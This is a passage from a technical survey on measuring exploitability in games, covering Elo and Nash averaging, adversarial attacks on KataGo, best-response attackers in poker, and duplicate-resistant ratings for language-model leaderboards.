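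The other game, Simple Push, has two landmarks, one of which is the target. The defender knows which one and tries to stay close to it, while the aggressor has to work out the target from the defender's movements. Attackers could not exploit self-play agents in the original game, so Czempin and Gleave added a channel through which each player could send one of 50 symbols. The symbols did not affect the rules or the score, and an ideal player would ignore them. Yet an attacker playing as the defender now scored almost twice as much against a self-play aggressor as the aggressor's usual opponent did.

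Training the aggressor against just two opponents removed most of this weakness. An attacker with as much training as the aggressor did about as well as an ordinary opponent, and one with twice as much did only slightly better. Adding more opponents, up to 16, did not clearly help further. Czempin and Gleave suggest that the number of opponents needed depends on how many broad strategies a game allows, and that PSRO might achieve similar gains with less compute.

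It is hard to predict from these games what would happen in Go. The attacks in the nine rounds took about 570 processor days on average, so 80 would take around 45,000, more than the entire training of KataGo's May 2024 network. Many of the 80 might also be similar, since all nine adversaries kept using rings. PSRO would face the same difficulty if its oracle kept returning variants of one attack, or if it failed to find the ring attack at all.

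The researchers propose two ways to make better use of the compute. Attack methods that need less of it would let the victim train against many more adversaries, and better learning methods could help the victim generalise from fewer. They also suggest updating the victim while attackers are still learning to exploit it. All the attacks described here were trained against frozen programs, so a changing victim could make a successful attack harder to develop.

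## Scores computed from known opponents

After each defence, KataGo did well against the old adversaries, and then a new adversary beat it. Any score based on games among existing players can similarly go out of date when a new player appears. How much the score changes depends on how it weights the opponents.

### Elo ratings

The Elo system gives each player i a single rating r_i. It predicts that i beats j with probability

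1 / (1 + 10^((r_j − r_i)/400))

Players with equal ratings should each win half of their games, and a player with a 400-point lead should win about 91%. After each game, i's rating changes by

K · (result − predicted probability)

where the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K is usually 16 or 32. An expected win adds little to a rating, and an upset adds a lot.

Because the prediction depends only on the difference between two ratings, Elo cannot represent a cycle. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A must have the highest rating, so the formula has to predict that A usually beats C. Rock, Paper and Scissors all get the same rating, and Elo predicts a 50% chance for every pair even though each result is certain. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, give the exact condition. If p_AB is the probability that A beats B, Elo can reproduce a set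 of win rates only if every three players satisfy

log(p_AB / p_BA) + log(p_BC / p_CB) + log(p_CA / p_AC) = 0

In a cycle, all three terms are positive. Balduzzi and colleagues examined one such cycle among Go programs, made up of a program called Zen and two versions of AlphaGo, one using a value network and the other a policy network:

| Game | Actual win rate | Elo | Multidimensional Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
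| Value network against policy network | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| Policy network against Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen against value network | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Elo picks the wrong favourite in two of the three games. Multidimensional Elo extends the system by giving each player two more numbers, x and y, and adding x_i·y_j − y_i·x_j to the rating difference. This lets it represent the cycle, but the extra numbers also come from past games, so they can't be used to predict the results of a player who has not yet joined.

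Suppose a Go program always beats an amateur, an adversary beats the program in 97% of games, and the amateur always beats the adversary. The 97% is the ring adversary's result against KataGo, and the other two results are assumed. If every pair plays equally often, the program's Elo rating is about 7 points above the amateur's, which is about 7 points above the adversary's. These ratings predict that the program will beat the adversary in 52% of games, but it wins only 3%.

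This gets worse if ten identical adversaries join instead of one, because the program then loses most of its games and the amateur wins most of theirs. The amateur's rating ends up about 717 points above the program's, so Elo predicts that the program will beat the amateur less than 2% of the time, even though it still wins every game between them.

### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues proposed Nash averaging to remove the effect of copies. They compute the equilibrium of the restricted game among the listed players and, if there are several, choose the one that spreads its probability most evenly. If p_j is the weight of player j in this mixture and a_ij is player i's payoff against j, then i's rating is its average payoff against the mixture:

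n_i = Σ_j a_ij · p_j

In the Go example, a player's payoff can be defined as its share of wins minus its share of losses. The program's payoff is 1 against the amateur, the amateur's is 1 against the adversary, and the adversary's is 0.97 − 0.03 = 0.94 against the program.

| Player | Weight before the adversary | Rating before | Weight after | Rating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 1 | 0 | 0.34 | 0 |
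| Amateur | 0 | −1 | 0.32 | 0 |
| Adversary | | | 0.34 | 0 |

In a three-player cycle, each player's weight is proportional to the margin between the other two, so the weights are 1, 0.94 and 1, each divided by their sum, 2.94. Against this mixture, the program gains 0.32 from the amateur and loses 0.32 to the adversary.

Balduzzi and colleagues use the logarithm of the odds as the payoff, which would be infinite for a certain win. If the two assumed results were 99% wins instead, their version would give weights of 0.36, 0.27 and 0.36.

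Adding the adversary changes the weights sharply, but the program's rating stays at 0. Its worst result against a known player falls to −0.94, and averaging over the mixture hides this loss. The amateur's rating rises from −1 to 0 although the amateur plays as before. A Nash average is therefore a poor substitute for exploitability, even when exploitability is measured only against the known players.

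The ratings also depend on including weak players. Without the amateur, the adversary would get all the weight, because the data would not show how badly it plays against anyone else. Balduzzi and colleagues recommend including every available player, since weak players and duplicates do not bias the result.

Copies don't change any of the ratings because only their total weight matters. If there are ten identical adversaries, the equilibrium can divide the weight of 0.34 among them in any way without changing anyone's payoff. The most even division gives each copy 0.034.

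Nash averaging also has drawbacks. In one of Balduzzi and colleagues' examples, turning a tie between two players into a very narrow win drops a third player's rating from 0 to −1.5. Small errors in estimated win rates can therefore change the ratings a lot. Researchers also use the method to rate agents on a set of tasks, but *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) argues that the result may depend on only a few tasks, even when much more data is available. And because the method ignores copies of a task, researchers can't give an important task more weight by duplicating it.

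### Comparing methods that find different policies

Methods such as double oracle and fictitious play each build their own list of policies, which makes the methods hard to compare. Wang, Ma and Wellman (2021), in *Evaluating Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, show that the comparison can be misleading if researchers poorly choose the mixture that represents each list or the opponents used to test that mixture.

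A symmetric game with three policies illustrates the problem with mixtures. B beats A by 0.1, C beats A by 3, and B beats C by 2. Both methods start with A and add C. Double oracle then returns C, which has an exploitability of 2, while fictitious play returns an even mixture of A and C, which has an exploitability of 1.5. Fictitious play looks better, although both methods have the same two policies. In the next round, double oracle adds B and solves the game. Fictitious play adds no new policy, but its exploitability still falls to 1.37 because its mixture shifts towards C.

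Wang and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the mixture by the same rule for every list. Ideally, this is the least exploitable mixture, whose exploitability is the population exploitability. When finding it takes too much computation, they suggest trying several rules and keeping the one that gives the lowest exploitability. In Leduc poker, this reduced the apparent advantage of projected replicator dynamics over double oracle but did not remove it.

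Measuring exploitability requires a best response from the full game. Many researchers who cannot compute one pool the policies from every method and run into a combined game. They simulate any matchups not already played, then measure each mixture's regret, which is the most the players could gain by switching to policies in the pool. The pool is only part of the full game, so this figure is a lower bound on the true regret.

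A lower bound can still rank the methods in the wrong order. Wang and colleagues tested this on Leduc poker, where they could compute exact best responses. They ran PSRO three times with each of three rules for choosing the training mixture. Each run produced 150 policies per player, so the combined game had 1,350 per player. They represented each run's list of policies by its restricted equilibrium. The equilibria from fictitious play had clearly higher true regret than those from the other methods, but lower regret in the combined game. Wang and colleagues suggest that the other methods' policies were bad at exploiting fictitious play's policies.

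In rock-paper-scissors, a score computed from known opponents can favor the more exploitable strategy. Suppose one method recommends Paper, another recommends Rock with probability 1/3 and Paper with probability 2/3, and neither has found Scissors. In the combined game, which contains only Rock and Paper, Paper has an exploitability of 0 and the mixture has an exploitability of 1/3, so Paper looks better. In the full game, Paper's exploitability is 1 and the mixture's is still 1/3.

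Adding runs to the pool can raise the lower bound for a given mixture but never reduce it. However, if every run misses the same strategy, as repeated searches from the same starting network may do, the bound does not reflect that strategy. AlphaStar's relative population performance has the same limitation. Training a new attacker is one way to search for strategies outside the pool.

### Leaderboards and duplicate entries

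Duplicate prompts and models have become a practical problem on public leaderboards for language models. On Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, people submit prompts and vote for the better of two models' answers. The site turns these votes into Elo-style ratings. Anyone can submit many similar prompts, and a company can enter several versions of the same model.

*Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liu, Gemp and colleagues, 2025) extends equilibrium ratings to this setting. It treats evaluation as a three-player game. One player picks a prompt, and the other two, called the king and the rebel, each pick a model to answer it. The king and the rebel earn more when their own model's answer is better, and the prompt player earns more when the answers differ clearly in quality. The rebel also receives a penalty for picking the same model as the king.

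This game is not zero-sum and may have many equilibria that give different ratings, so the method needs a rule for choosing one. Choosing the most even mixture no longer removes the effect of copies. With one copy of prompt A and nine copies of prompt B, a mixture that weights all ten entries equally gives B 90% of the weight. Liu and colleagues instead define a measure of evenness that accounts for how similar the entries are, so that A and B get half each. They start from this balanced mixture and gradually adjust it until it becomes an equilibrium.

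Liu and colleagues tested the method on 17 models and 500 prompts, then added prompts chosen to make Gemini 1.5 Pro look bad. With 250 of these, the model's Elo rank fell sharply, but its equilibrium rank stayed first even with 500. Gemini 1.5 Pro also judged the answers, and the researchers warn against treating the rankings as an objective comparison of the models. The guarantee covers only exact copies, though near-copies affected the results gradually in their tests.

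*Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu et al., 2025) rates strategies without having to choose one equilibrium. It uses coarse correlated equilibria, in which players may coordinate their choices and none can gain by committing to a single strategy in advance. A strategy's rating is the change in payoff from committing to it, so it is never above zero. The algorithm finds a joint distribution that minimizes the largest of these changes, fixes the ratings that cannot go any lower, and repeats the process for the rest. The ratings are unique even when several equilibria produce them, and copying a strategy does not change them. The method works for any number of players and in games that are not zero-sum.

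A company can also benefit from chance by entering copies of its model. In *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that each copy gets its own random set of votes, and the company benefits if any one of them gets lucky. If ten companies each enter one equally good model, each has a 10% chance of coming first. If one of them enters five copies instead, its chance rises to 5/14, or 36%. In simulations based on Arena's ratings, some models gained at least seven places from one extra copy.

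As a remedy, Hays and colleagues ask each company to rank its own models. No model can score higher than one that its company ranked above it. If a company enters two copies of a model and the lower-ranked copy gets lucky, its score is lowered to match the other's, so the extra copy gives the company no second chance. Hays and colleagues prove that copies bring almost no benefit once there are enough models and votes. However, companies may not know which of their models is best, or may have reasons to rank them dishonestly. A variant ignores a company's ranking where the votes already separate the models clearly.

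Kaggle's Game Arena, a platform on which language models play one another, uses several of these scores. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) rates models with an Elo-style system in chess and with Liu and colleagues' method in the social deduction game Werewolf. In poker it ranks them by average winnings, which depend heavily on which models take part. Grok 4 came third of ten models because it won by large margins where it did well, although it had a winning record against only three of its nine opponents. GPT-5 mini came last, yet it won 65% of its matches against Gemini 3 Pro.

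Rating methods that resist copies prevent redundant entries from affecting the ratings. The Go adversary adds something new, so it should affect them, but none of these methods can account for it before somebody finds it.

### Was the old policy a mistake?

Before anyone knew of the adversary, choosing the Go program over the amateur was optimal against every known player. Whether it was also a mistake depends on how much a player can be expected to know. This question does not arise in ordinary game theory, which assumes that all players know every possible action. In a game with unawareness, a player may overlook some actions without realising that any are missing.

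Schipper (2021), in *Discovery and Equilibrium in Games with Unawareness*, distinguishes learning, in which a player rules out possibilities, from discovery, in which it adds possibilities it had never considered. In the paper's first example, a manager can do a job herself or delegate it to an employee. She knows of two actions the employee might take, and delegating is better for her in both cases. But the employee has a third action, which pays him 10 and her nothing. She delegates, he takes the third action, and she discovers that it exists, so next time she does the job herself.

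Both players acted rationally the first time, but Schipper argues that their behaviour was not an equilibrium in any useful sense, because playing the game once changed how the manager saw it. He calls a game self-confirming if rational play reveals nothing that would change how any player sees it. He proves that in every finite game with unawareness, rational play can lead through a series of discoveries to a self-confirming game, which has an equilibrium.

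Such an equilibrium may still leave important actions undiscovered. In Schipper's second example, the manager also has a later move that would benefit both players, but the employee does not know about it. Once the manager discovers the employee's third option, she stops delegating, so the employee never reaches the point where he would see her later move. The situation is stable, but both are worse off than they could be. If the employee had made an apparently irrational choice early on, they would have discovered the better outcome.

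Go looked similarly stable before 2022. The ring attack begins with moves that look terrible, so people trying to play well had little reason to make them. A PSRO run is stable in the same misleading way when it stops because its learned oracle has missed a winning strategy.

Players can choose only actions they are aware of, which is one reason to judge a choice by what the player knew. *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness* (2025) restricts players in this way because it aims to describe rational play. By this standard, the manager was right to delegate, and a player who knew only Rock and Paper was right to choose Paper. Calling these choices mistakes would require players to prepare for something they had never thought of. It would also make careful decisions indistinguishable from careless ones, since both can fail because of something nobody knew.

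The case for judging a policy by the full game is that an opponent's options do not depend on what the player knows. KataGo's network was just as vulnerable the day before the ring attack became public as the day after. Judging only by known opponents would also let a developer get a perfect score by never looking for new ones, because in a symmetric game, a policy that has only faced itself has an exploitability of 0 relative to its list of known opponents.

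Although a policy's safety should be judged against the full game, a person's decision should be judged by what was known at the time. This includes the decision to stop looking for attacks, and a developer can be at fault for stopping too early. The pass attack on KataGo without search took so little computation that a modest test would have found it. The ring attack took about a hundred times as much, so missing it is easier to excuse.

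People can also know that their list is probably incomplete without knowing what is missing. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) contrasts a decision-maker that is always certain the truth is among the explanations it is considering, even after repeated surprises, with one that allows that it may have overlooked something. The second still cannot simply assign a probability to an explanation it has never thought of.

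"Reverse Bayesianism", which *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (2024) attributes to Karni, Vierø and Hayashi, is a proposed rule for updating beliefs after a discovery. It keeps the relative likelihoods of the known possibilities the same. Suppose the owner of a Go program thinks its next opponent is twice as likely to be an amateur as a professional. If the owner then discovers the adversary and gives it a 10% chance, the other two chances become 60% and 30%. Equilibrium weights do not follow this rule. In the Go example, the weights of the program and the amateur went from 1 and 0 to 0.34 and 0.32. A discovery can therefore leave beliefs about the known opponents almost unchanged and still completely change which policy to choose.

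The ring attack on KataGo could reasonably have surprised a careful observer in 2022. By 2024, new attacks had repeatedly beaten later KataGo networks that resisted the old ones. Anyone who then declared the latest network safe because it beat every known adversary was making a mistake by either standard, because they were ignoring evidence they already had.

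## Estimating exploitability with trained attackers

In a small enough game, a computer can find a policy's worst-case opponent exactly, even if nobody has ever used that opponent's strategy. In larger games, researchers have to search for a strong opponent, and they cannot tell how far the one they find is from the worst case.

### Computing the worst case exactly

The exact calculation works backwards from the end of the game. When the fixed policy σ is to move, the value of a position is the average value of the possible moves, weighted by σ's probabilities. When the opponent is to move, the value of the position is the value of the opponent's best move.

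Hidden information complicates this, because the opponent has to choose the same move in all positions that look the same to it. Suppose a poker program is equally likely to hold a strong hand or a weak one. It always bets with the strong hand and a third of the time with the weak one, so after a bet it has the strong hand with probability 3/4. The pot then contains 5 chips, and calling costs 1. If the opponent's cards beat only the weak hand, calling gains 5 chips a quarter of the time and loses 1 otherwise, for an average gain of 0.5. Folding gains nothing, so the best response is to call.

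Public software for doing this in larger games was scarce, so most researchers either measured exploitability in tiny games such as Leduc poker or compared win rates in large ones. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, consider both unsatisfactory. Win rates are hard to interpret in non-transitive games. Tiny games reward very precise probabilities in a few recurring situations, whereas a policy for a large game must handle a vast number of situations it has never seen. Much of the evidence for the PSRO variants described earlier comes from Leduc poker, so the objection to tiny games applies to it too.

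Rudolph and colleagues therefore released exact calculations for five larger games:

| Game | Situations the players can face | Value to the first player |
|---|---|---|
| Liar's Dice, two five-sided dice each | 15.7 million | 0.018 |
| Phantom noughts and crosses | 6.0 million | 0.667 |
| Abrupt phantom noughts and crosses | 23.3 million | 0.550 |
| Dark Hex on a 3 × 3 board | 6.1 million | 1.000 |
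| Abrupt dark Hex on a 3 × 3 board | 27.3 million | 0.384 |

In Hex, each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. In the phantom and dark games, players cannot see each other's moves. A player who picks an occupied cell must choose another, except under the abrupt rules, where the player loses the turn. The software stores each player's possible sequences of moves instead of the whole game tree. It takes roughly 30 to 90 seconds to score a pair of policies.

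Rudolph and colleagues used it to compare seven learning methods. Four were PSRO, neural fictitious self-play, ESCHER (which is based on counterfactual regret minimisation) and R-NaD, the method behind the Stratego program DeepNash. The other three were general-purpose policy gradient methods, which directly adjust a network to make rewarding choices more likely. One of these, magnetic mirror descent, moves from the current policy π_t to the policy π that maximises

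E[q(A)] − α · KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) · KL(π, π_t)

Here q(A) is the value of action A, KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, ρ is usually the policy that chooses at random, and α and η are constants. The first term favours good actions, the second keeps play partly random, and the third limits how much each update changes the policy. In rock-paper-scissors, plain self-play can cycle through strategies forever, which the second term counteracts. PPO and PPG, the other two policy gradient methods, have parts with similar effects.

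The comparison took 7,000 training runs of 10 million steps each. For every method and game, the researchers tried 50 settings, then repeated the best five with ten new random seeds. The three policy gradient methods had the lowest exploitability overall and were about equally good. Neural fictitious self-play and R-NaD sometimes came close. ESCHER did badly in all five games and PSRO in three. In dark Hex, PSRO reached an equilibrium with some random seeds but not with others under the same settings, so a single PSRO run is weak evidence of how well the method works.

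These results cast doubt on the belief that games with hidden information need specialised algorithms. Rudolph and colleagues suspect that earlier studies tuned PPO poorly or gave it too little randomness. But they tested only the original 2017 version of PSRO, and four of their five games are similar. PSRO also divided its 10 million steps among many responses, and preliminary experiments suggested that all the methods would have improved with more training.

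### What an imperfect attacker proves

Go and no-limit poker are far too large for an exact calculation, so researchers test policies against the best attacker they can build. Let π′ be any attacker that follows the rules and sees only what a player may see. The minimum over all opponents includes π′, so

min over π of u(σ, π) ≤ u(σ, π′)

Subtracting both sides from the value of the game reverses the inequality:

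e(σ) = v − min over π of u(σ, π) ≥ v − u(σ, π′)

The attacker's result therefore gives a lower bound on exploitability. The bound is too low by u(σ, π′) − min over π of u(σ, π), which is how much more a perfect opponent would win than π′ does. Measuring that gap requires the best response, which nobody can compute.

The bound also depends on v. In phantom noughts and crosses, the first player can secure an average of 0.667, so a first-player policy that averages 0.5 against an attacker has an exploitability of at least 0.167, despite its positive score. Swapping sides removes the need to work out v, since the value is then 0.

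A weak attacker can make a very exploitable policy look safe. Suppose that before a game of rock-paper-scissors, the opponent types a ten-digit number that doesn't affect the rules. Policy P ignores the number and plays Rock 40% of the time and Paper and Scissors 30% each. Policy Q always plays Rock after one particular number and otherwise plays all three moves equally often.

| Policy | True exploitability | Likely result of a learned attacker after a million games |
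|---|---|---|
| P | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Q | 1 | 0 |

The attacker soon learns to play Paper against P. An attacker that tries a million random numbers against Q has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding the right one, so it almost certainly breaks even. The test ranks Q as the safer policy, although a perfect opponent would win every game against it. Someone who could read Q's program might find the number in minutes.

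Using the same attacker on every policy does not prevent this. The thesis *Reinforcement Learning* describes such a test for agents that play Street Fighter II. A PPO attacker trains against each finished agent until it stops improving, and its win rate is the measure of the agent's exploitability. The thesis recommends identical training settings for fairness, but one method can still suit some victims better than others, as it suits P better than Q. Even an unbeatable agent loses half of its games to a copy of itself, so only an attacker win rate above 50% shows that an agent is exploitable.

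### Local best response in poker

Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, built a simple attacker called local best response. It plays heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, in which players choose the size of their bets and which has more than 10^160 decision points. The attacker looks only one action ahead:

1. At the start of a hand, it gives equal probability to every pair of cards the opponent could hold.
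2. Each time the opponent acts, it asks the opponent's program how likely that action would have been with each pair, and updates the probabilities.
3. It values each of its own options as if both players will only check or call from then on.
4. It takes the option with the highest value, or folds if none is above zero.

If the pot is P, calling costs c and the attacker's chance of winning is w, the value of calling is

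w · P − (1 − w) · c

If the attacker raises by a, the opponent folds with probability f. Let w′ be the attacker's chance of winning if the opponent stays in. The value of the raise is

f · P + (1 − f) · [w′ · (P + a) − (1 − w′) · (c + a)]

In the earlier example, calling is worth 0.5. Suppose a raise of 2 makes the opponent fold every weak hand and keep every strong one. Then f is 1/4 and w′ is 0, so the raise is worth 1.25 − 2.25 = −1, and the attacker calls.

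Lisý and Bowling tested four programs from the Annual Computer Poker Competition, including Slumbot and Act1, which came second and third in 2016. Each lost more than 3.18 big blinds per hand, where a big blind is the larger of the two bets players must make before seeing their cards. Folding every hand loses only 0.75. But in the matches between the top three programs of 2016, the winners gained less than 0.024 big blinds per hand, so the competition results did not show how exploitable the programs were.

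The programs had computed near-equilibrium strategies for a simplified version of poker that groups similar hands and allows only a few bet sizes. Grouping the hands caused most of their losses, since the attacker won most of its money with bet sizes that the simplified game already included.

Another program kept every hand separate but considered only two bet sizes, the pot and all of the player's chips. When the attacker is limited to the same bet sizes, a full best response wins only 0.09 big blinds per hand, while local best response loses 0.536. With 56 bet sizes, local best response wins 2.403. The program was much easier to beat in the full game than in its restricted one. The first comparison also shows that a simple attacker can lose badly even when the program has a small weakness.

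Local best response is sensitive to how researchers set it up. It tends to bet everything as soon as it is the favourite, when waiting for more cards would tell it whether the bet was wise. Against a player who always calls, a perfect opponent wins about 50 big blinds per hand. Local best response wins 34 if it may bet from the start, and 49 if it has to wait until the third of the four betting rounds. The table gives its winnings against the two 2016 programs:

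| Attacker's options | Slumbot | Act1 |
|---|---|---|
| 56 bet sizes, from the first round | 0.763 | 2.429 |
| 56 bet sizes, from the third round | 3.763 | 3.302 |
| Two bet sizes, from the third round | 4.020 | 2.597 |

Slumbot looks much less exploitable than Act1 in the first row and more exploitable in the other two. Lisý and Bowling conclude that Act1 was the least exploitable of the competition programs they tested, although Slumbot had beaten it in the competition. The highest figures for the two programs support this, but both are lower bounds, and a better attacker could change the order again.

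### Training an attacker with search

Assuming that both players will check or call makes sense only in poker. Timbers and colleagues replaced this rule of thumb with a neural network that learns to estimate how good each situation is for the attacker. Their method, ISMCTS-BR, combines the network with a deeper search.

Before each move, the search simulates many continuations of the game. Each simulation begins by drawing the opponent's hidden information from its exact probabilities, which the search calculates from the opponent's policy and moves so far, as local best response does. The rest works like KataGo's search, except that the opponent's moves come from the opponent's own policy. After each game, the network learns to predict the result and the moves the search favoured.

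Timbers and colleagues first checked the method in games small enough for exact answers. They stopped an equilibrium solver after ten iterations so that its policies would still have weaknesses. In three small versions of Goofspiel and four of the board game Scotland Yard, the learned attacker won between 94.9% and 99.9% as much as an exact best response. In limit hold'em, they compared estimates of NashConv for three simple policies, in thousandths of a big blind per hand:

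| Policy | Exact | Learned attacker | Local best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fold | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Always call | 2,330 | 2,270 | 2,310 |
| Random | 8,800 | 7,960 | 5,690 |

The learned attacker did much better against random play, where assuming that the opponent will call is a poor guide. But its good results on small games and simple policies did not carry over to a strong program. Against a reconstruction of the 2016 version of Slumbot, the learned attacker used about 130 of Google's TPU chips and won 1.259 big blinds per hand. That is more than local best response won when it could bet from the first round, but less than a third of the 4.020 it won under a rule, chosen by people who understood poker, that made it wait before betting.

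Timbers and colleagues also attacked two Go programs they had trained with the AlphaZero method. One learned to predict the game's final result, and the other learned to match its own estimate 25 steps later. The 25-step version won 77% of the games between them, but the attacker beat it about 40% of the time and beat the final-result version about 20% of the time. Both programs examined 800 continuations per move, but the attacker's search predicted their moves from their networks alone.

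Timbers and colleagues concluded that the final-result version was less exploitable despite being the weaker player. The evidence for this is poor. An attacker that wins only 20% or 40% of its games gives a negative lower bound, which is uninformative because exploitability is never negative. The match between the two programs gives a more informative bound. The 25-step version wins 77% of its games against the final-result version, so the final-result version's exploitability is at least 0.77 − 0.23 = 0.54.

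Training the attacker in stages then raised its results to around 90%, which gives a lower bound on exploitability of about 0.8. The attacker first played a program that examined one continuation per move, then progressed through six more levels, up to 800 continuations per move. Its earlier losses had therefore come from how it was trained, and were little evidence of how safe AlphaZero was.

### Measuring the attacker's effort

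Exploitability doesn't measure how hard a weakness is to find. In Leduc poker, a policy that always folds has an exploitability of 1, and a policy from seven iterations of an equilibrium solver has 1.01. Timbers and colleagues found that their attacker had more difficulty learning to exploit the solver's policy. This difference is visible in a graph of the attacker's results during training but not in the final scores.

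*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* proposes three definitions of robustness that do not require an exact best response. Under one of them, a program is human robust if no opponent can get it to make a game-losing blunder that a human would avoid. KataGo fails this test because it loses to the ring attack, which amateurs can learn to defend against. This definition doesn't require estimating the worst case, but someone has to judge what humans would do. It also excludes weaknesses that humans would share.

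Training-compute robustness is high if training an adversary that beats the program takes a lot of computation. The computation used in a successful attack is only an upper limit on this amount, since another method may need less. A failed attack doesn't establish a lower limit, because a different method might have succeeded with the same amount of computation.

Researchers often express the attacker's compute as a share of the victim's, which can be misleading. The original ring adversary, which attacked KataGo, took about 2,200 processor days to train, and the adversary that beat the transformer program took about 2,600, including the earlier versions they started from. Yet the first used about 14% as much computation as its victim and the second 4.7 times as much, so the transformer seems over 30 times as robust when compute is expressed as a share. The shares differ mainly because the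 transformer itself took so little computation to train. A developer who wants to know how much compute an attack takes needs the absolute figure as well.

Inference-compute robustness, which the paper calls the most speculative of the three, is high if a program can efficiently overcome its weaknesses by using more compute at inference time. KataGo needed only a few dozen visits to withstand the pass attack, but ten million did not stop the ring attack. To test this fairly, researchers have to train the attacker against deep search too. Otherwise, an attack may fail at high visit counts only because the attacker was never trained against a victim that searches so deeply.

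### What a test should report

Readers can judge how much an attacker's low win rate means only if the researchers describe the attack in some detail:

- What the attacker could see. The attacks on KataGo used what the researchers call grey-box access, to the network's outputs but not its weights. Reading the weights might reveal something like policy Q's secret number, while an attacker that can only play ordinary games may learn less.
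- How much computation each attacker used, and whether it was still improving when training stopped. The ring adversary learned to beat deep search only late in its training.
- Where training started, since this affects which weaknesses an attacker finds.
- How many attackers the researchers trained independently, including those that failed. Reporting only the best one can also exaggerate the result. If 20 attackers each have a true win rate of 50% and play 100 games, the luckiest will win about 59 on average. Playing new games with the chosen attacker removes this error.
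- How much the victim searched before each move, in training and in the final test, and how much the attacker searched.
- Whether the victim could adapt. If the victim learns between games, the researchers can treat a whole match as one long game and train the attacker to win matches.

Failed attacks never prove that a victim is safe, but 20 failures from varied starting points, using as much compute as successful attacks on similar programs, are much better evidence of safety than one short failed attempt.

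### When the players share a goal

All these methods assume that the attacker gains whatever the victim loses. If two players are supposed to cooperate, the partner that minimises the victim's reward just doesn't help or gets in the way. No policy can do well with such a partner, so the test reveals nothing about the victim.

In *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025) propose requiring the attacker to be rational, meaning that its policy is a best response to at least one policy the victim could have played. In the game below, modelled on their example, the victim picks a row, the attacker picks a column, and both receive the number in the cell.

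| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | −1 |

An unrestricted attacker always picks E, and the victim gets −1 whatever it does. A rational attacker can only pick actions that are a best response to some victim strategy. That rules out E but allows C, the best response to A, and D, the best response to B. If the victim always picks A, the rational attacker picks D and the victim gets 0. This is a real weakness, and the victim can fix it by mixing A and B evenly, which gives it 0.5 on average against either C or D. In a zero-sum game, restricting the attacker this way changes nothing, because the most damaging attacker is already a best response to the victim.

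Checking every possible partner would take too long, so the training method gives the attacker a practice partner called a manipulator. The attacker learns only to maximize its reward with the manipulator. The manipulator learns to change its play so that the attacker learns behavior that works badly with the victim. After training, the researchers discard the manipulator and pair the attacker with the victim.

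Lauffer and colleagues tried this on Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. A policy trained by self-play scored 240 with a copy of itself but only 4.6 with the attacker. The attacker had learned to move anticlockwise around the kitchen, which is sensible with a partner who does the same, but the self-play policy relied on both cooks moving clockwise, so the two blocked each other.

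Another test used a game in which two players who cannot see each other's position earn rewards for collecting coins of the same colour. An ordinary attacker reduced every victim's score to 0 by collecting nothing, so the victims could not be compared. One rational attacker barely affected a victim trained by self-play, which scored 0.96. A second rational attacker looked for behaviour that another partner could handle but the victim could not, and cut the same victim's score to 0.16. A victim trained with rational attackers scored 0.85 and 0.84 in the same two tests. Even a rational attacker can therefore miss a serious weakness, and testing with only the first would have ranked the self-play victim higher.

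The definition of rationality also allows outright sabotage if some partner can hold the score at zero no matter what the other player does, because every policy is then a best response to that partner. The training method is probably stricter in practice, because an attacker learns nothing from a partner with whom every choice gives the same score. The attacker also spends a small part of its training trying to do well with the victim.

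### Programs judged by wins

Many developers still rely mainly on match results. In *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write search programs that can play many different games. They compared these programs with 15 established search methods in more than 400 games, and the new programs ranked highest overall. They calculated exploitability in only three games: Kuhn poker, Leduc poker and Liar's Dice.

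The language model also wrote code for each game, including a component that guesses the opponent's hidden cards or dice from its moves. Adding this component raised the program's exploitability from 0.91 to 1.21 in Leduc poker and from 0.47 to 0.57 in Liar's Dice. Li and colleagues explain that a worst-case opponent can deceive a program that draws conclusions from the opponent's moves. A player who always folds in Leduc poker has an exploitability of 1, so the complete program would lose more to a perfect opponent than that player would.
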